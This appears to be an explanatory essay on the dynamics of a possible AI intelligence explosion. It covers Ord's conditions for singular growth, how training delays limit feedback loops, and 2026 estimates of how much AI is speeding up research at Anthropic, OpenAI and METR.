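The delays also affect some uses of AI more than others. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Slow institutions could therefore hold back the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers.

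Kapoor and colleagues also raise doubts about whether AI can automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, and most tests of automated AI research use the verifiable kind. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable result: an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so the two results are compatible. Both results cover only particular systems, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve.

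### Which limits reach AI research itself?

In the software loop, AI agents can change a training method, run it and measure the result inside a data centre. They still need compute for these experiments, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. A shortage of biological data could therefore leave AI mediocre at biology for years without slowing its work on algorithms.

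The hardware loops depend more on slow physical experiments. A digital mind that reasons faster can suggest a better material for chips, but engineers still have to make and test it. Politics can also hold these loops back. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Slow adoption outside AI companies can also weaken the loops. It reduces the revenue that pays for chips, and it leaves developers with less data, because AI systems at work produce records that later systems can learn from. This would weaken the economic loop most. A software explosion lasting only months would depend much less on outside adoption.

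The most serious data problem for the software loop may be a shortage of good judgements about research. A test can show within hours that a small model trains faster, but not whether an unusual research programme will lead to something important in five years. Genewein and colleagues describe a related problem. Developers need quick, reliable measurements of general intelligence, but once a system is beyond human level, they can no longer compare its answers with people's. Without such measurements, self-improvement could stall, or AI could keep improving at tests that no longer measure what its developers want.

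AI could still improve the many parts of AI research that do have quick tests. How far the loop could go as a result depends on whether AI can become skilled at open-ended research by practicing on checkable problems. The rejected papers suggest that it had not by late 2026, but they don't show that it can't.

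## How short can one round of improvement become?

A better AI system can't help with research until developers have trained, tested and deployed it. The research equation leaves out this delay, so gains compound continuously in the equation.

Ord compares the real process to the feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often don't notice steps that short, but in AI research a step can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, as in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

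### Why rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, the research equation becomes dA/dt = c · A^p, where c is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord's letter for this exponent is r. It is a different number from λ/β, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

Suppose p is 2, A starts at 1, and c is 1 per three months. The smooth equation reaches infinity after exactly three months. If the same gains arrive only at the end of each three-month round, the rule is A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n², and the result is very different:

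| Time | Rounds completed | A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1,806 |
| 18 months | 6 | About 10^13 |
| 2 years | 8 | About 10^52 |

A stays finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have happened by then, and each adds a finite amount. But by 18 months it has passed 12 orders of magnitude, Forethought's midpoint estimate of the most that software could improve.

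The example also shows why a falling doubling time doesn't prove that growth is singular. Between months 15 and 18, A doubles more than 21 times, or about once every four days, even though the round still takes three months.

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Growth is singular if, and only if, both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
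- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

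Two of Ord's examples show that whether a process reaches infinity in finite time has little to do with speed in the ordinary sense. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two months it is above 10^619. It never becomes infinite, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … months, grows without limit. In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A rises from 1 to about 3 in the first two months, and after 13 months and a million rounds it is only about 15. Yet only the second process is singular, reaching infinity after about eight years.

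### What a three-month delay does

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result without separate rounds. They assume that an improvement takes a time D to reach the automated workforce, whereas the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the newest discoveries:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · A(t − D)^λ

Here A(t − D) is the efficiency of the systems that are doing the research now. Writing B for A^β simplifies the equation to:

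dB/dt = βc · B(t − D)^r

The r in this formula is again λ/β. During the first stretch of length D, the right-hand side depends only on what happened before the start, so B grows by a finite amount. The values of B in that stretch then determine its growth in the next, which is also finite, and so on. B is therefore finite at every date, however short the delay.

If r is above 1, growth is still faster than any exponential. In the long run, each delay roughly raises A to the power r, which multiplies its logarithm by r. With D in years, the logarithm grows by a factor of r^(1/D) each year. For an r of 1.4 and a delay of three months, this factor is 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. Once growth has settled into this pattern, a system at a thousand times its starting efficiency would reach about 300 billion times its starting efficiency a year later.

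It takes years to settle, though, and until then the delay slows progress considerably. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and no delay, efficiency reaches infinity after 17 to 19 months, depending on how we interpret the first doubling time of 4.5 months. With a three-month delay, and no improvements waiting for release at the start, efficiency has risen only about tenfold by month 17. Progress then takes about four years to become ten times as fast as at the start, compared with the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated. When it reaches that speed, efficiency has risen more than 100-million-fold, compared with 370-fold without the delay.

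Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional, instantaneous feedback loop. Real AI research has no instantaneous loop, but some of its loops are millions of times as fast as others.

### Rounds of seconds, months and decades

AI can improve AI in several ways, and the time each takes depends on how much of the system has to change. The times below come from Ord and from Chan and colleagues.

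| What AI improves | Length of a round today | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: the instructions, tools and software around a model | As little as seconds | The model |
| A finished model, through further training | Less than a full training run | Its basic design |
| A new model, trained from scratch | Three months or more | The chips |
| The supply and quality of chips | Years | The way factories print them |
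| The successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method | Decades | The physical limits of computing |

The fastest rounds probably contribute least. An agent could rewrite its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside never changes. Such a loop can still amplify the gains from slower ones. If each gain in AI led to a further gain 20 percent as large through better scaffolding, the loop strength would be 0.2, and the gains from slower rounds would end up 1.25 times as large, though developers would still have to wait for the next model.

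Further training is a more promising way to avoid long waits, because developers can keep improving the same model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Further training can teach a model new skills and better habits of reasoning. But most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from the transformer, a new architecture, and developers had to train new models to benefit from it.

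### Can training runs get shorter?

Training runs for the largest language models have been getting longer, which is the opposite of what the Zeno condition requires. Epoch AI found in 2025, based on 38 models, that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

The trend toward longer training runs has an economic limit, according to *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A developer who starts a run early gets more training time but has to use older chips and methods, so a competitor who starts later can overtake them. The paper put the limit at 14 to 15 months. In 2025, Epoch AI lowered the estimate to about nine months and expected the longest runs to reach that length around 2027.

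The update assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of L years then delivers effective compute in proportion to:

L / 4.05^L

This is greatest when L is 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. The formula also suggests that if algorithms improved ten times as fast, as they might in an explosion, the best length would fall to about a month, because a longer run would be out of date before it finished. Faster progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten the rounds.

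For a given gain in efficiency, the more a developer shortens its training runs, the less each model improves. A developer whose methods become twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. If every round doubles efficiency and the developer splits the gain evenly between shorter runs and more effective compute, each run is 29 percent shorter than the last and uses 41 percent more effective compute. If the first run takes 90 days, the next three take about 64, 45 and 32 days. If runs could keep shrinking this way without limit, infinitely many would fit into about ten months.

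Tom Davidson relies on the same possibility in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note. He concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. In his simulations, if the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

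These figures suggest that retraining could lengthen an explosion from three or four months to most of a year. They don't show how short a training run could eventually become. Like the experiments Trammell describes, a training run has steps that must happen in order, and hardware limits how fast each step can be done.

Developers also have to test whether the new model is better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the increasing resources needed for validation may limit growth. If a more capable model needs harder or longer tests, testing could take up most of a round in which training lasts only days. A company could skip some tests, but then a flawed model might do the research for its successor.

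Hardware rounds may even be getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning it and having it. Larger projects need more construction, power and equipment.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they stop shrinking at some minimum, growth ends up exponential when each round adds a fixed percentage and linear when each round adds only a fixed amount. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and describes four phases an explosion could then go through.

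The table gives an invented example. Every round before the last phase improves A by 30 percent. In phase 1, each round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, until rounds last a week.

| Phase | Length of a round | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0. People do the research | 13 weeks | 2.9-fold a year |
| 1. AI takes over more and more of it | Falls from 13 weeks to 1 over about 28 months | Speeds up throughout |
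| 2. AI does all of it, at a steady speed | 1 week | 840,000-fold a year |
| 3. A approaches a ceiling | 1 week | Slows towards zero |

Only phase 1 is super-exponential. Growth then settles at a constant rate, with each year bringing 13 years' worth of progress at the old rate. A singular curve fitted to phase 1 would match it well but would wrongly predict infinity about ten weeks after the phase ends. If A could rise by 12 orders of magnitude in total, phase 2 would complete the rest of that rise in about 19 months.

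The example assumes that a week is long enough to produce a 30 percent gain. If a round could be no shorter than a month, phase 2 would produce roughly 23-fold growth a year, equal to three years of progress at the old rate. The minimum length of a round therefore matters much more in practice than whether growth is singular.

### What could set the ceiling?

In the research equation, A never stops rising, though it rises more and more slowly when r is below 1. Ord attributes this unending growth to the equation's simple form and sees several places where a real explosion could level off.

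The most distant limit is that of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, would lose some lopsided games and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Resources could run out before intelligence reaches that limit, since our solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may also fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best way to use that chip.

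Training data could set a lower ceiling if it lacks knowledge that people never put into words. An intelligence explosion might stop even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an explosion would continue until it produced something close to a perfect reasoner. If a lower ceiling stops it, the resulting AI could be much less capable, and two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

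Some measures of capability could reach infinity even if all these limits hold. One example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. When the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100 percent, and it may still be unable to do anything else. Ord borrows a distinction from physics, where some infinities are real features of a model and others come only from the choice of coordinates.

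### Explosive without being singular

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord said that self-improving AI was unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility was credible and one of the biggest issues in AI. His main doubt was about breakthroughs rather than the length of the rounds. He thought AI research might still need major breakthroughs and saw little evidence that AI could supply them. Even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer, because researchers also have to decide what to build.

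However, Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems now predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. That is part of what Ord thought was missing, though choosing among ideas is easier than coming up with a new architecture. Ord considered an explosion quite plausible if AI could replace the full range of human researchers' skills, but even then he was unsure whether progress would speed up before it levelled off.

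Ord's theorem doesn't count against an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, which only requires AI to compress years of progress into months or less. Ord makes this point himself. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make a large difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how long AI takes to reach human level and how much longer it takes to become superintelligent. In the model, even this weak feedback brings both dates forward. Stronger feedback shortens the second period much more than the first because its effects have longer to compound, although growing difficulty eventually ends the acceleration. Two forecasts could therefore give nearly the same date for human-level AI but very different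 estimates of how long people would then have to adjust.

It would be hard to tell from early growth which kind of explosion was under way. A measure of AI capability might grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in a year but never become infinite. Ord concludes that a few months of data can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for full training runs and for later training on checkable tasks. A drop in a company's generation time from three months to three weeks would matter even if its latest model was only a little better than the last.

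Ord summarized Davidson's most likely outcome as about five years of AI progress in one year, followed by a plateau. He called the number guesswork and said the effects of such a speed-up would depend on where the plateau was. In the five years before the interview, AI went from systems that predated ChatGPT to the coding agents of 2026. Fitting that progress into one year would have been very disruptive, but people could more or less have managed the resulting technology. Five years of progress from a higher starting point might produce technology they could not manage.

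## What do measurements at AI companies show so far?

Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate how strong the feedback in AI research has become. In September 2026 they judged it too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Their result depends on how much a better model speeds up research, which nobody has measured directly. Most figures AI companies publish are only loosely related to that speedup.

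### The 15 percent threshold

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In their formula, acceleration sustains itself if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

(returns to research effort) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

- Returns to research effort, r, come to about 1. The 2024 study of language models found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Staff at leading companies and the world's supply of AI chips also roughly tripled each year.
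- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is about 6.5. Across models, doubling the training compute goes with about 4.5 more index points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
- They found almost no evidence on the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

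To reach the threshold, one more index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how near that is, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

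They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### From 9 percent to a loop strength

Cunningham and colleagues stop at the comparison of 9 percent with 15. Their formula allows a further step, which is not in their paper. In the notation of the research equation, their last two elasticities multiply to s, the effect of better algorithms on research effort, so the product of all three is the loop strength:

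k = 1 × 6.5 × ln(4)/16 = 0.56

If the elasticities stayed constant and staff and chips kept growing steadily, a k of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would. Dividing the rounded percentages (9 by 15) gives a k of 0.6, which would make it 2.5 times as fast.

Both numbers depend heavily on the staff's fourfold estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the source, a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

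Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "four times as productive" can mean several things. The strictest meaning is that the company would be just as well off if AI disappeared and its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post's author guesses the true multiplier in this sense was about 1.55.

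Even if staff really worked four times as fast, research would not be four times as fast, because experiments also need compute. In the author's rough formula, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. The table shows how these assumptions affect k.

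| Assumption | Research speedup over 16 index points | Gain per point | k | Eventual growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research is four times as fast | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3-fold |
| Staff are four times as fast, but compute matters too | 2.1-fold | 5% | 0.31 | 1.4-fold |
| Staff are 1.55 times as fast, and compute matters too | 1.3-fold | 1.5% | 0.10 | 1.1-fold |
| Research is four times as fast, and algorithms improve tenfold a year | 4-fold | 9% | 1.2 | Accelerates by itself |

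The last row uses another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which counts improvements to the whole process of building a model, not only to the first stage of training. It raises r from 1 to 2.1, and k passes the threshold.

The growth of the index fits a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms better than a tenfold one. A tenfold improvement should add 15 points a year, and training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year should add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. With a threefold improvement, the predicted total is about 17. Anthropic's version of the index rose by only about 15.5 points a year before its recent acceleration, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview.

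### What the companies count

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae later reported, citing an October securities filing, that Claude's share passed 90 percent in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

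Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for code they would never have written themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so it didn't bring any research project forward by four years.

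Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads, by having its own models rate the work. It concluded in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the work in August, with people supervising. Chan and colleagues trace the rise from 1 percent in March, while Anthropic's own estimate starts from under 1 percent in February.

 The two starting points are compatible, and on either one the share rose more than 20-fold in about half a year.

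Claude's share of the work also differs from the resulting speedup. If people would otherwise have had to do that 26 percent themselves, and Claude's work on it takes none of their time, they would finish in 74 percent of the time, which makes research 35 percent faster. The gain is smaller if some of it is work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, like the 800 fixes. On the other hand, the 26 percent leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

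Anthropic's tests of research skill show that AI helps most with making code run faster. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed it up. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The test included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude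 generally has better judgement than researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay.

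An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. If it were worth a tenth as much, 3.1 agent-workdays would add 31 percent to the human workforce. OpenAI found that agents often still need steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

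OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. That is closer to a measure of research, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### What eight times as much code implies

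METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI models, published a formula for turning extra code into extra research. It assumes that research combines coding with other work, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers then divide their time as well as possible. Let β be the share of time that coding took before AI (a different β from the one in the research equation), g the speedup in coding and σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. The speedup of research, U, and the growth in code output, M, are then:

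U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is the number that Anthropic publishes, so one can solve for U. If coding used to take half of the time, the results are:

| σ | Research speedup if code output rises 8-fold | Research speedup if code output rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

For an eightfold increase in code, the formula gives nearly the same answer whatever the value of σ, which nobody knows. Thomas Kwa, who proposed the method, relied on this coincidence. It no longer holds for a 45-fold increase, where the answer ranges from about 4 to 12 depending on σ, so counting code is now less informative about research.

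Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One reader objected that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. The formula treats all the extra code as useful, so its estimate is too high if much of that code goes into testing weaker ideas.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. Self-reports like Anthropic's poll could contain the same kind of error.

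The trial tested early-2025 tools on large projects that the developers already knew well. METR's newer data, summarised in a progress report (METR, 2026), suggest that more recent tools do speed developers up. The size of the gain is unclear because the method no longer works well. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of developers were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

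In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would then save 20 percent of the total time. But if the developer submitted only the other six, because they don't mind doing those by hand, the trial would measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and it lacks data on the developers who use AI most.

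METR (2026) went back to asking people, with more careful questions, in its May 2026 survey of technical workers. Respondents reported a median speedup of 3-fold, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. When asked about each date in the same wording, they put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

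Benchmarks can mislead in the other direction, by making AI look more useful than it is. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then checks its fix with the project's own tests. Anthropic says models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. But Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and others titled *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, meaning that the projects' maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. On tasks from its trial, METR (2025) had already found that an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

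### Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI makes research faster, models should improve faster too. They have, but the first acceleration came too early for coding agents to have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

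That acceleration may also be narrow. In another analysis, Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth measure, from a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

A second acceleration appeared in 2026, this time at Anthropic. If the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth on the company's version of the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Splitting it one model later gives a factor of 4.28, because Mythos Preview then dominates the new trend. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, since one unusually large training run could explain the jump.

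Given the slope of 6.5, this was a reasonable suspicion. Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than the model released two months before it, whereas the old trend would have added fewer than 3. Training it with 2.3 times as much compute as the trend implied would account for the difference. But sustaining growth of 28.8 points a year through compute alone would require training compute to grow about 35-fold every year, instead of four- to fivefold.

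By autumn there was more than one model to go on. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. Its main figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), are:

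- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than its figures implied, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.
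- AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR calls this a guess and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

METR's comparison period starts at about the time of Epoch AI's earlier break, so this doubling comes on top of that one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the later doubling.

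Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI, rather than by more compute, as a warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

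METR's estimate can also be used to check the staff poll. Redwood Research's post attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to growth in training compute. If AI contributed 80 percent of a doubling, it made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, so algorithmic progress must have been 2.2 times as fast. By the post's formula, staff would have to work about 4.2 times as fast to achieve that, well above its author's guess of 1.55 for the spring. Either AI's help grew a lot by October, or the formula or METR's guess is wrong.

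### A doubled pace does not reveal k

A k of 0.56 would eventually speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of almost exactly 2.2. Other values of k also fit an acceleration of that size, because progress also speeds up when research effort jumps once and then gets no further help from AI.

Suppose staff and chips triple every year, λ and β in the research equation are both 1, and a new tool doubles research effort overnight. Progress immediately doubles in speed, but the easier ideas then run out sooner, and after a year progress is only 20 percent faster than before the tool arrived. If k were above 1, progress would instead keep accelerating, even if staff and chips stopped growing. The two cases look the same at the start, and Anthropic's faster trend was about a year old when METR measured it.

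The trend has lasted a year, which counts against a single jump in late 2025. It could still be a series of jumps, one for each new model, which would fade if new models stopped helping more than their predecessors did. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speedup. However, limits such as a shortage of experimental compute would barely show when the pace has only doubled, even if they later held progress to a few times today's pace.

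### What data would narrow the estimate

The most useful figure may be the training compute of models released since 2024, which companies mostly don't disclose. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from better algorithms. That matters for the calculation above, where k is 0.56 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 1.2 if they improve tenfold.

Companies could also publish what share of their research budget goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend efficiently, the gain in research effort per index point equals this share times a constant, γ, which measures how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if γ is 0.3, and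 even the whole budget would fall just short if γ is 0.15. At a share of 10 percent, k would be only 0.1 to 0.2, much lower than the staff poll suggests.

A trial could measure the gain per point directly by giving some research teams a stronger model than others. A difference of one index point would be hard to detect. With models five points apart, a gain of 9 percent per point would make the better-equipped teams 54 percent more productive, and a gain of 15 percent would make them twice as productive. The trial would avoid METR's problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, since every team would have some.

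The estimate of 6.5 also needs checking, because it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, while Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at large scales than at small ones. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at several scales would show how much of the gain would remain if training compute stopped growing.

For now, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard figures, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. METR had close access, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible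 interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the question.
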